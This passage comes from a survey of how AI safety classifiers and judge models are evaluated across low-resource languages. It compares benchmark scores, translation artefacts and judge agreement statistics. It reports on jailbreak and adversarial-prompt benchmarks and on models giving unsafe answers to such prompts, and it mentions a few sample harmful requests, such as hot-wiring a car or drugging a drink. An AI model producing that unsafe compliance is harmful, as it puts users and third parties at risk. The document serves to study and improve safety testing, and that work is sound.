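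| Test items per language | About 1,725 | About 1,725 on PolyGuard's test | About 2,000 in each of the two largest sets |
| Human checks of test items | About 25 per language | Relies on existing benchmarks | None reported |
| Best F1 | English, 77.7% | English, 78.4% | English and Javanese, 86.3% |
| Worst F1 | Chinese and Russian, 70.4% | Chinese, 76.6% | Icelandic, 82.6% |

Qwen measured the F1 scores of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard for detecting harmful responses on PolyGuard's test. CREST's scores are averages over six sets of prompts, so they are not comparable with the other two classifiers' scores.

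At least 71 of the 119 languages Qwen3Guard claims to support have no score in either multilingual test. On RTP-LX, scores for 30 of the 40 languages are reported only as a single average, 83.9%. The claim of 119 languages rests largely on the general-purpose model Qwen3Guard is built on, since Chinese and English make up nearly half of the classifier's own training data, and all languages outside the top 13 together make up less than 6%.

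*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) uses similarities between languages to cover 100 of them. Bansal and Mishra started from an existing model pre-trained on 100 languages and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly the model represents them. They then trained the classifier on one or two well-resourced languages per cluster, 13 in all. In a side experiment, a version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9% in Assamese, against 84.7% for a version trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version scored slightly higher than the one trained on Sindhi.

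That is encouraging for an auditor who wants to borrow information from related languages. But all of these tests use machine translations of the same English prompts, and real Assamese and Hindi messages may differ more than the translations do. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that translation quality limits what can be concluded from their scores, especially in low-resource languages.

Researchers disagree about the resource class of Thai, as they do with Bengali and Hindi. Bansal and Mishra count Thai among the 11 low-resource languages in their test, while Kumar and colleagues include it in the 17 languages that PolyGuard covers and say that their classifier does not extend to low-resource languages.

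### Comparing two classifiers in Hausa

CREST comes in a smaller version, CREST-Base, and a larger one, CREST-Large. One of the tests used for both is RedTeam2k, a set of 2,000 harmful prompts. On its Hausa translation, CREST-Base has an F1 score of 87.84% and CREST-Large has 87.61%.

Because every prompt is harmful, neither version can produce a false positive. F1 then depends only on recall, r:

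F1 = 2r / (1 + r), so r = F1 / (2 − F1).

Recall is therefore 78.3% for CREST-Base and 78.0% for CREST-Large. The gap is about 0.4 points, or seven prompts out of 2,000. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.783 × 0.217 / 2,000 + 0.780 × 0.220 / 2,000 ) ≈ 1.3 points,

which gives a margin of 2.6 points, about seven times the gap. The test cannot tell which version is better in Hausa.

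Both versions classified the same prompts, so comparing only the prompts on which they disagreed would be more precise. Even then, a difference of seven prompts would exceed sampling error only if the versions disagreed on fewer than 13 of the 2,000.

CREST-Base caught 82% of the Javanese prompts and CREST-Large caught 75%, a difference larger than its margin of sampling error of about 2.5 points. CREST-Base, the smaller version, therefore has higher recall on these translations. The margin does not include translation error. If the translator garbled many of the Javanese prompts, adding more prompts from the same translator would not fix the problem.

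### Why F1 depends on the share of harmful items

The Hausa test cannot show how many harmless messages either version would block. Four of the six sets that Bansal and Mishra used contain only items labelled harmful, so a classifier that flags everything would score 100% on each.

A fifth set, JBB-Behaviors, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones. A classifier that flagged all 200 would get an F1 of 66.7%. CREST-Base scored 66.4% in Hausa, 67.0% in Pashto and 62.4% in Thai. If at least 35% of the prompts in the sixth set are harmful, a classifier that flags everything would beat CREST-Large's average across all six sets in each of the 11 low-resource languages.

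The general formula shows why. If r is recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of items that are harmful, then out of N items there are πrN true positives, π(1 − r)N false negatives and (1 − π)fN false positives. Putting these into the definition of F1 and dividing through by πN gives

F1 = 2r / ( 1 + r + f(1 − π)/π ).

The formula multiplies the false positive rate by the ratio of harmless to harmful items. That ratio is 0 when every item is harmful, 1 when half are, and 49 when 2% are. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical classifiers and one that flags everything.

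| Share of harmful items | Cautious: recall 70%, false positive rate 2% | Aggressive: recall 90%, false positive rate 20% | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| 76.6% | 82% | 92% | 87% |
| 50% | 81% | 86% | 67% |
| 10% | 74% | 49% | 18% |
| 2% | 52% | 15% | 4% |

The aggressive classifier scores higher than the other on a typical benchmark and much lower on a test set closer to real traffic, although neither classifier's recall or false positive rate has changed. The share of harmful items can also create a false difference between languages. If 60% of the Zulu items in a test are harmful and 40% of the Igbo items are, a classifier with identical error rates in both languages will have a higher F1 in Zulu. This is another reason to report recall and the false positive rate separately, along with the number of harmful and harmless items in each language.

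### RabakBench and what an average hides

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced RabakBench, a test built around the speech and concerns of Singapore. They collected forum comments in Singlish, an English-based creole with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil elements, and rewrote some as requests to a chatbot. They also had language models write items designed to fool five existing classifiers.

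Chua and colleagues compared six language models with six human annotators on 50 examples and chose three of the models to label the items by majority vote. GPT-4o mini then translated all 1,341 items into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by sample translations from local experts, so only the Singlish text is local writing.

The table shows F1 for six of the 13 systems tested.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
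|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% | 63.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% | 47.3% |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3% | 58.2% | 36.2% | 43.5% | 45.0% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.6% | 21.5% |

WildGuard and DuoGuard have nearly the same average, but DuoGuard is mediocre in all four languages, while WildGuard is good in Singlish and close to useless in Tamil. WildGuard's F1 of 2.3% in Tamil means that it caught only about 12 of the 1,027 harmful items. An operator serving Tamil speakers could not learn this from the average.

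An average over more languages can hide an even lower score in one of them. Qwen3Guard's average of 83.9% across 30 languages on RTP-LX is consistent with a score of zero in one language and an average of 86.8% in the other 29. Publishing the score for every language, or at least the lowest score, would rule this out.

RabakBench's scores also need caution because about 76.6% of its items are harmful, so a classifier that flags everything would score 87%, higher than the average of any system tested. The test is also harder on some systems than on others. Language models tried to fool five classifiers, and the items that succeeded went into the test. Four of those classifiers, including AWS's, are among the 13 systems later ranked, and their scores are probably lower than they would be on a fresh sample of Singlish.

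Chua and colleagues report 95% intervals, which is rare in this field, but theirs are far too narrow. Most extend about 0.1 points either way, while an F1 near 80% on 1,341 items has a margin of about 2 points. The intervals came from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test items at random and recomputes the score. Their widths are about what one would get from the uncertainty of the average over 1,000 redraws, rather than the spread of the redraws themselves. The 2.7-point lead of gpt-oss-safeguard over Qwen3Guard in Singlish is therefore much less certain than the reported intervals suggest.

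Text that mixes languages, as Singlish does, is not always harder to classify than fully translated text. Kumar and colleagues found that the classifier MD-Judge had an F1 of 83.0% on English items, 42.5% on translated items and 74.1% on mixed-language items. PolyGuard's F1 varied much less, at 87.9%, 83.0% and 85.1% respectively. A classifier trained mainly on English can still use the English words in a mixed sentence.

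### Rankings on African tests

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages and tests whether a classifier can apply a written policy. It started with English questions from a project in which 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote adversarial queries. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should handle each question. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages.

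The table gives F1 for six of the eight safety classifiers tested.

| Classifier | All in English | African conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
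| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |

The 120-billion-parameter model drops from second place in English to fifth of eight when both texts are in the African language. PolyGuard overtakes Qwen3Guard, although PolyGuard's stated coverage includes none of these languages and Qwen3Guard's includes 119 languages. On RabakBench, by contrast, Qwen3Guard ranked first and a smaller PolyGuard model averaged only 51.6%.

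Part of the change comes from policy rather than language. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard apply fixed definitions of harm, and UbuntuGuard counts them as wrong whenever its own rules lead to a different label. That probably explains much of their poor performance in English, a language both were trained on. About half of the conversations break the rules, so flagging everything would score about 67%, which is higher than either classifier's score in any column.

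The test also has few items in some languages. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded items that scored below a cutoff on an automatic measure of translation quality, which they calibrated on 20 items in each of four languages. The filter left 435 test items in Swahili, 98 of the original 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. If about half of the 39 Nyanja items are violations, a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The filter also kept the items with the best machine translations, so they may not represent the original questions.

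Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) relied much more on human labels in *AfriGuard*. They used Grok 3 to write scenarios set in African countries, with two harmless and two harmful English prompts for each. Three native speakers of the relevant language labelled every prompt, and annotators corrected the machine translations. The test has 982 to 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages, based on only about 250 scenarios per language. Prompts that share a scenario are likely to be similarly difficult, so the sampling error is larger than it would be with 1,000 independent prompts.

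In Azime and colleagues' tests, nearly half of the safety classifiers had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less in the African languages. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for harmful prompts with the F1 for harmless ones. Half the prompts were harmful, so flipping a coin would score about 50% and flagging everything would score 33%. These classifiers therefore did little better than chance at best. The ranking of models changed here too. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version beat the 27-billion one, whereas in Qwen's tests on RTP-LX the larger version was ahead by six points.

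## Experiments comparing translated and native test prompts

Nearly all the tests described so far used prompts that people or software translated from English. A bad translation can remove a prompt's harmful meaning, so that its label no longer fits. Even when the meaning survives, the translated text can stay closer to English than what speakers of the language write, which makes it easier for the system to handle than real messages.

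A bad translation can make a classifier look less accurate than it is and a chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose a translator turns a question about selling drugs into one about selling medicine, and the test keeps the label "harmful". If a classifier correctly passes the question, the test counts a false negative, which lowers the classifier's measured recall. If a chatbot gives a harmless answer, the test counts it as resisting an attack.

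The second error comes from translationese, the traits that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the language. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), translations tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional, and translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones. Classifiers may also handle translated text better because they were trained on it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the multilingual data for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard relies substantially on machine translation of English safety data.

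### The same questions in two translations

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 "decision models", language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. The tests covered 17 kinds of task in English and 13 other languages, with up to 100 items per benchmark in each language.

On matched items, every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. The average loss was 3.5 points, ranging from 1.6 in Malay to 7.8 in Tamil. The models' confidence fell by only 1.8 points, so thresholds chosen in English gave lower accuracy in other languages. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 90.0% in Tamil. Resetting the threshold with 200 labelled items per language raised accuracy to 94.7% on average. However, the models had to accept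 fewer answers to reach 95%, an average of 73% compared with 85% in English.

The measured loss also varied with the source of the translation. It was 4.1 points on items translated or written by people, 5.3 points on items that benchmark authors translated by machine, and 0.6 points on items that Du and colleagues translated with a language model. These groups contain different tasks and languages, so the translations may not explain the differences.

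The team ran a paired control on two benchmarks to isolate the effect of translation. Belebele tests reading comprehension, and XNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. All 25 models answered the same items in English, in each benchmark's human translation and in the language model's translation.

| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation | Difference between translations, with 95% interval |
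|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% | 3.6 points |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% | 9.0 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Belebele, Swahili | 98.8% | 95.0% | 98.1% | 3.1 (0.0 to 6.8) |
| Belebele, German | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 0.1 (−1.0 to 1.2) |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% | 5.9 points |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% | 9.4 (3.2 to 15.6) |
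| XNLI, Swahili | 91.2% | 80.0% | 84.4% | 4.4 (−2.1 to 10.4) |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. An auditor using only that translation would have reported a gap to English of 1.1 points instead of 4.7 on Belebele, and 4.1 instead of 10.0 on XNLI.

The intervals are wide because each language has only 100 items per benchmark, and testing more models does not add items. The 23 comparisons also reuse the same English questions, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among 23 separate experiments would be.

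Du and colleagues suggest that the language model's translations stay close to the English source, which makes them easier for these models. The human translators may instead have made mistakes, which would lower scores for reasons unrelated to how people write. The control compares scores rather than translation quality, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only one machine translator and no safety test.

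Machine translation does not always raise scores this much. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) compared official translations of 25 school-test questions in 43 languages, which had gone through several rounds of review, with Google Translate versions. Claude models scored 92.3% on the official translations and 92.8% on the machine translations, while GPT-5.1 scored 89.5% and 90.1%.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), whether a model scored higher on human or machine translations depended on the model. A base model answered 95.6% of human-translated Greek mathematics problems correctly but only 90.7% of machine-translated ones. Three fine-tuned versions of it scored one to three points higher on the machine translations than on the human ones. Their training data came from the same model family as the translations, so they had learned that family's style of Greek. A check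 of just 250 human-translated items revealed this advantage. A safety classifier could gain the same advantage if one model family translated both its training data and its test prompts.

### When each language has one translator

Du and colleagues also tested the models on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of harmful and harmless requests. On the benchmark's existing translations into eight languages, the models scored between 4.4 and 7.5 points lower than in English. Du and colleagues translated the set into five more languages. The loss was between 0.9 and 1.9 points in four of them and 6.8 points in Tamil.

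The difference between the two groups could come from either the translation source or the language, because no language was tested with both translations. The models saw Thai only in the benchmark's own translation and Tamil only in the new one, so translation source is confounded with language. Separating the two effects would require translating the same prompts into the same language by both methods. Both translations were also made by machine, so the comparison doesn't test human translation.

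Confounding can also change which language looks worst. Across all tasks, the models lost slightly more accuracy in Tamil than in Swahili, but on the safety tasks they lost 15 points in Swahili and only 5 in Tamil. Du and colleagues attribute this difference to the toxicity items, which were translated into Swahili by people and into Tamil by a language model. An auditor who overlooked this might assign the next annotators to the wrong language.

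Better translation of safety prompts can also expose more failures. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found more harmful responses in isiXhosa and isiZulu when people translated the prompts than when software did, though the two conditions differed in other ways too.

### What native speakers found in MultiJail

Human translators also make mistakes. Native speakers translated MultiJail's prompts from English. To check the translations, Zhang and colleagues asked one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to compare all 315 prompts in their language with the English and rate each pair from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (fluent, with meaning and tone intact). The speakers rated 40 pairs as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so about 11% of the 945 pairs were defective.

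Even so, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap (τ, the extra difficulty in the item response model described earlier). This is partly because most translations were good, and differences in quality cannot explain why the gap varies among well-translated prompts. The average gap was 0.58 for the worst pairs and 0.13 for pairs rated 4 or 5, but the worst pairs were too few (40 of 945) to have much influence on the overall pattern.

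Mistranslation can still make individual test prompts useless. Among the 50 pairs with the largest gaps, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and a question about drugging someone's drink became one about drinking it.

Mistranslation may not fully explain even these cases. The hot-wiring prompt also had a very large gap in Thai, although its Thai version was not among the six. Something about the request itself, or its English wording, must also contribute to the gap.

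Translation errors can have a small effect on a classifier's overall recall and a large effect on its recall for one category. Suppose a test has 300 harmful prompts, and translation has made 12 of them (4%) harmless. A classifier catches 90% of the prompts that are still harmful and correctly passes the other 12, but the test counts those 12 as misses. Its measured recall is 0.9 × 288 / 300, or 86%, which is 4 points too low. If five of the 12 are among the test's ten prompts about theft, its measured recall for theft is 45%, half the true figure. An auditor comparing languages might accept the 4-point error, but one looking for the classifier's weakest category would be badly misled by the theft figure.

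Good translations can also fail to carry over the context. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers review 30 pairs with perfect ratings and very large gaps. In 12 of them, they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers, or wording that seemed less threatening in their language. The speakers did not review well-translated prompts with small gaps, which may contain such mismatches just as often.

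### Checks that miss bad translations

Most researchers cannot afford to have a native speaker read every prompt, so they rely on automatic checks or samples. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* used an unusually thorough set of checks. It translated seven English test collections into 11 languages with GPT-5-mini and verified automatically that each output had the right structure and was not empty. A later language check found that 274 of the audited items (1.2%) were still in English. Of these, 179 came from XSTest, which measures over-refusal (3.6% of its translations). Leaving those items in the test would have counted the model's behaviour in English towards its results for another language.

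In two of the collections, the pipeline initially failed to produce 978 of 6,820 translations, and retries recovered all but four. Translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, so dropping the failures may remove the most harmful prompts from some languages and not from others.

Checking whether the harmful meaning survives is harder. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, labelled each prompt as harmful or harmless without seeing its other versions. Its label for a translation matched its label for the English 92.6% of the time. When the same model saw each translation beside its source, it rated 99.6% of the translations as keeping the intent or mathematical content. Labelling errors affect the first figure, since the model's labels differed from the original ones on 11.3% of the English prompts. The second figure may be too high, because language models tend to rate leniently. The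 true rate of damaged translations is unknown without verified ratings by bilingual people.

Automatic scores of translation quality cannot replace checks by native speakers. In MultiJail, the average correlation between four such scores and the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores might help an auditor decide which prompts to check first, but an auditor who relied on them alone would miss many bad translations.

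Having people check a small sample of translations can estimate how common bad ones are, but it leaves most of the bad ones in the test set. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, reviewers checked 720 prompts and replaced 28, or 3.9%. The rate was highest in Tamil, at five of 60. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) combined automatic scores with native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language. If 4% of a language's translations are bad, a random sample of 50 will contain two bad ones on average, and none 13% of the time.

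### Translation, adaptation and native authorship

Besides translating prompts, researchers can adapt them to a local context or have native speakers write new ones. Each design allows different comparisons.

| Design | What stays the same across languages | What an auditor can compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The request and everything it refers to | The same request in different languages | Omits harms that have no English counterpart |
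| Adaptation | The kind of request, while names, places and institutions change | Languages, and foreign with local context if both versions exist | The local version may be more or less harmful than the original |
| Native authorship | At most the labelling policy | Systems within one language | Prompts may be harder in one language than in another |

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that a translated test keeps the English test's idea of what counts as harm. Its prompts instead cover 25 kinds of harm specific to each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws.

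Adapting prompts' local references as well as translating them can separate the effect of language from the effect of local context. For *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), professional translators produced four versions of 670 adversarial prompts, in English and Korean, each with US and Korean references. Another 565 prompts had no local references and needed only a translation. On a severity-weighted harm scale from 0 to 100, 14 models' responses scored on average about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower with Korean references than with US ones, an effect that a test using only translation would have missed.

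Adapted prompts can still reflect how the originals were developed. The researchers had refined many of the adversarial prompts against US-centric models. When they reduced the requests to one or two plain sentences, the average difference in compliance between the languages was only 0.9 points, but closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean and open models complied 6.0 points more often.

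*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared translated and adapted prompts in 60 languages. Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English prompts, 5.3% of the translated ones and 2.6% of the adapted ones. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the rates were 0%, 13.7% and 11.9%. Adaptation lowered the average unsafe-answer rate for seven of the eight models, though the adapted set is smaller and more selective. The adapted set also includes attacks that succeeded where the translated versions failed.

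The labels also need checking after adaptation. Native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of Neuwinger and colleagues' harmful labels but only 65% of their harmless ones. A model that refuses a prompt labeled harmless may therefore be right, and the measured over-refusal rate may be too high.

Replacing names also tests less than native writing does. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that classifiers generally handled Southeast Asian landmarks, festivals and public figures well when the intent was clear, but struggled with taboos specific to the region. Such taboos would rarely appear in prompts translated from an English list. Even local writing, such as RabakBench's Singlish items, is not a random sample of what users send, because a test's makers choose what to include.

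### Why more labels cannot repair the wrong sample

If a test draws on the wrong population, labelling more of it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The typical error combines the bias, which is the difference in recall between the test items and real messages, with random sampling error:

typical error = √( bias² + p(1 − p)/n ),

where p is recall on the kind of item sampled and n is the number of harmful items. More labels shrink only the second term.

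Suppose a classifier catches 90% of translated harmful prompts but only 75% of the harmful messages that speakers actually write.

| Harmful items labelled | Expected estimate | Margin of error | Typical error from the true 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 translated | 90% | 5.9 points | 15.3 points |
| 10,000 translated | 90% | 0.6 points | 15.0 points |
| 10 real messages | 75% | 27 points | 13.7 points |
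| 100 real messages | 75% | 8.5 points | 4.3 points |

The 10,000 translated prompts give a narrow interval around a biased estimate. Ten real harmful messages give a very uncertain estimate, but its typical error is smaller. If the bias were only 2 percentage points, an auditor would need more than 400 real harmful messages to do better than the translated test. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the bias, which an auditor can measure only by labelling some real messages. At the 2% prevalence assumed earlier, finding ten harmful messages requires labelling about 500.

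## Studies checking automatic judges against native speakers

Labelling 500 real messages in each of 200 languages would take 100,000 human labels, ten times the budget assumed earlier. Most researchers therefore use a judge model. They give it a written policy, a scoring scale, the user's prompt and the response, and it returns a label, sometimes with a short reason.

An automatic judge can be given a Hausa response directly or in English machine translation. Direct judging depends on how well the judge handles Hausa. Translation lets the judge work in its strongest language but may lose the harmful meaning, as some of the MultiJail translations did. Both methods rely on systems trained on little Hausa text, so automatic labels are likely to be least accurate in the languages with the fewest people available to check them. The errors may also be biased. If a judge misses harmful responses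 more often in Hausa than in English, the model being tested will look safer in Hausa than it is.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared direct judging with judging after translation for Igbo and Swahili responses. Each response got one label from direct judging and two from judging translations made by different systems. All three labels matched for between 60.3% and 85.5% of responses. The study had human reference labels only for English, Chinese and Hindi, so it could not show which method was more accurate in Igbo and Swahili.

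### How often researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. It found 650 papers that mention judge models in their titles or abstracts. Of these, 49 also mention multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of those use a model to evaluate outputs.

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. Two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not check it directly. Three of those eight used the judge on text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Of the 23, two checked only English, three checked only some of their languages, and three did not report which languages they checked.

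The review concludes that researchers still mostly validate judges only in English, but its table lists more than half of the 23 papers as having checked every language they used. Language coverage is a bigger gap. None of the 33 papers includes an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages included are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. Only four of the papers concern safety or toxicity, and just one of those compared its judge with reference labels. The review left out papers in which a model labels existing text, so its counts do not describe research on safety classifiers as a whole.

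It makes four recommendations:

- Validate the judge in every language in which it is used.
- Have people evaluate at least a subset, report statistical confidence, and document who those people are.
- Use other measures where they work as well as a judge.
- Consider cultural knowledge and real-world use as well as language.

### How 95% agreement can hide half the unsafe responses

Researchers usually report how often the judge and a human labeller agree. When unsafe responses are rare, even a poor judge can have a high agreement rate. In this invented example, native speakers and a judge label the same 1,000 responses.

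| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers: unsafe | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Speakers: safe | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the native speakers on 950 of 1,000 responses (95%) but misses half of the unsafe ones, so it gives an unsafe rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. A judge that labeled every response safe would still reach 90% agreement.

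Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same overall rates but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Here p_e = 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, so κ = (0.95 − 0.86) / 0.14 = 0.64. The judge that calls everything safe has a kappa of 0.

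Kappa is hard to compare between languages because it depends on the share of responses that are unsafe. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Its kappa is 0.79 if 10% of responses are unsafe and 0.41 if 1% are. In an extreme case from *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two judges labelled 2,691 responses from one model. One judge marked five responses as unsafe and the other marked 19, with only one in common. They agreed on 99.2% of responses, but their kappa was 0.08.

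An auditor learns more from the judge's recall and false positive rate in each language, which are also needed to correct the judge's estimates. Measuring recall, however, requires a reasonable number of responses that native speakers have labelled unsafe.

### Agreement in individual languages

Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-5.2, the judge in their refusal study, on 30 responses in each of ten languages. Two members of the team labelled the responses. One agreed with the judge on 93.2% of them (kappa 0.80) and the other on 96.6% (kappa 0.83). Native speakers assessed only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses, and the team relied on Google Translate for the other languages.

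Agreement was perfect in Swahili, while in Chinese the two kappas were 0.56 and 0.90. This difference is not enough to conclude that GPT-5.2 judges Swahili better than Chinese. If about 12% of the responses were unsafe, as in the team's larger comparison of judges, each language had about four unsafe responses. A judge that misses half of unsafe Swahili responses would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. Also, GPT-5.2 read the responses in Swahili, while the people it was compared with read an English translation and would miss any harm that the translation had removed.

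Two studies in South Asian languages compared an automatic judge's labels with those of people who know the languages. For *IndicSafe*, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Their kappa with GPT-4o averaged 0.63 across languages. *IndicSafe* suggests that many disagreements were borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised the overall kappa only from 0.64 to 0.67. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found higher agreement between its judge and native speakers when the only labels were safe and unsafe, with kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi.

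*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether three judges could tell compliance from refusal when users asked for misinformation. The judges matched human labels more than 85% of the time in most languages, but their accuracy was notably lower and more variable in Igbo. The languages tested have far more text than most.

Judges also do worse on subtle harm. In *RTP-LX*, De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on toxic prompts in 28 languages. The models were generally acceptably accurate but agreed poorly with people on how toxic a prompt was overall. They had particular trouble with microaggressions and bias, which depend heavily on context.

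Evidence from outside safety is mixed. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges the same answers in up to 20 languages per task (25 in total). They measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, treating each language as a labeller. Kappa averaged about 0.3, and consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages. However, every answer in the test was correct, so a few scattered errors could push kappa close to zero. On one task, GPT-3.5 was right 97.7% of the time but had a kappa of 0.14. Because the test included no bad answers, the study also provides little evidence about how often judges overlook them.

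In *M-GATE* (2026), which tests grammar and translation, the average scores of three judges and three people correlated about as well in low-resource languages (0.78) as in high-resource ones (0.80). *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found weaker agreement in Bashkir. Judges and native speakers agreed moderately on grammar (a correlation of 0.46), but their scores had no significant correlation on whether the text was correct Bashkir. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a judge validated on one task or language will work on another.

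### How the choice of judge changes the results

The table shows how unsafe rates changed when researchers scored the same responses with a different judge. The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the last from the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*.

| Model tested | Original judge | Replacement judge | Unsafe rate, original | Unsafe rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
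| Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash | 6.4% | 17.4% |

The three models in Zhang and colleagues' test kept the same ranking, but GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate rose by almost half. In the Gemini pilot, the unsafe rate nearly tripled, while the refusal rate hardly changed. The two judges disagreed about refusal on 49 of 2,376 responses, 25 in one direction and 24 in the other, so their refusal counts differed by one. Judges can recognise a refusal fairly easily, but they seem to differ on how much detail makes an answer dangerous.

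After the main experiment, two people labelled 185 of its responses, and an adjudicator settled the few cases they left open. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with the final refusal labels on 182 responses and with the final unsafe-content labels on 178. The published counts and kappas imply that the people found about 15 unsafe responses. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed one of these and flagged six safe responses, so it reported about 20, overstating the unsafe rate in this sample by about a third. The prompts were only in English, Chinese and Spanish, so the audit provides no evidence about low-resource languages.

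*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges in six languages. GPT-4o mini wrote English responses to 56 prompts about violence, crime and similar harms and to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance. Google Translate put them into the other languages. The judges then answered yes or no on six criteria, including whether each response was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained warnings.

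The table gives their agreement on whether a response was safe, in four of the languages. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works with any number of labellers.

| | English | Arabic | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and crime: raw agreement | 92% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Violence and crime: alpha | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Advice: raw agreement | 74% | 79% | 75% | 78% |
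| Advice: alpha | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

For violence and crime, alpha was clearly lower in Telugu than in English, although raw agreement did not show this. Agreement on refusal stayed high in every language, with alphas of about 0.9.

On advice, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict, even in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the responses unsafe because it treated any such advice from a language model as unsafe. The judges disagreed about policy, so a majority vote among them would only reflect which models the auditor had picked. The study had no human labels, so it could measure how often the judges agreed but not how often they were right.

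### When speakers disagree

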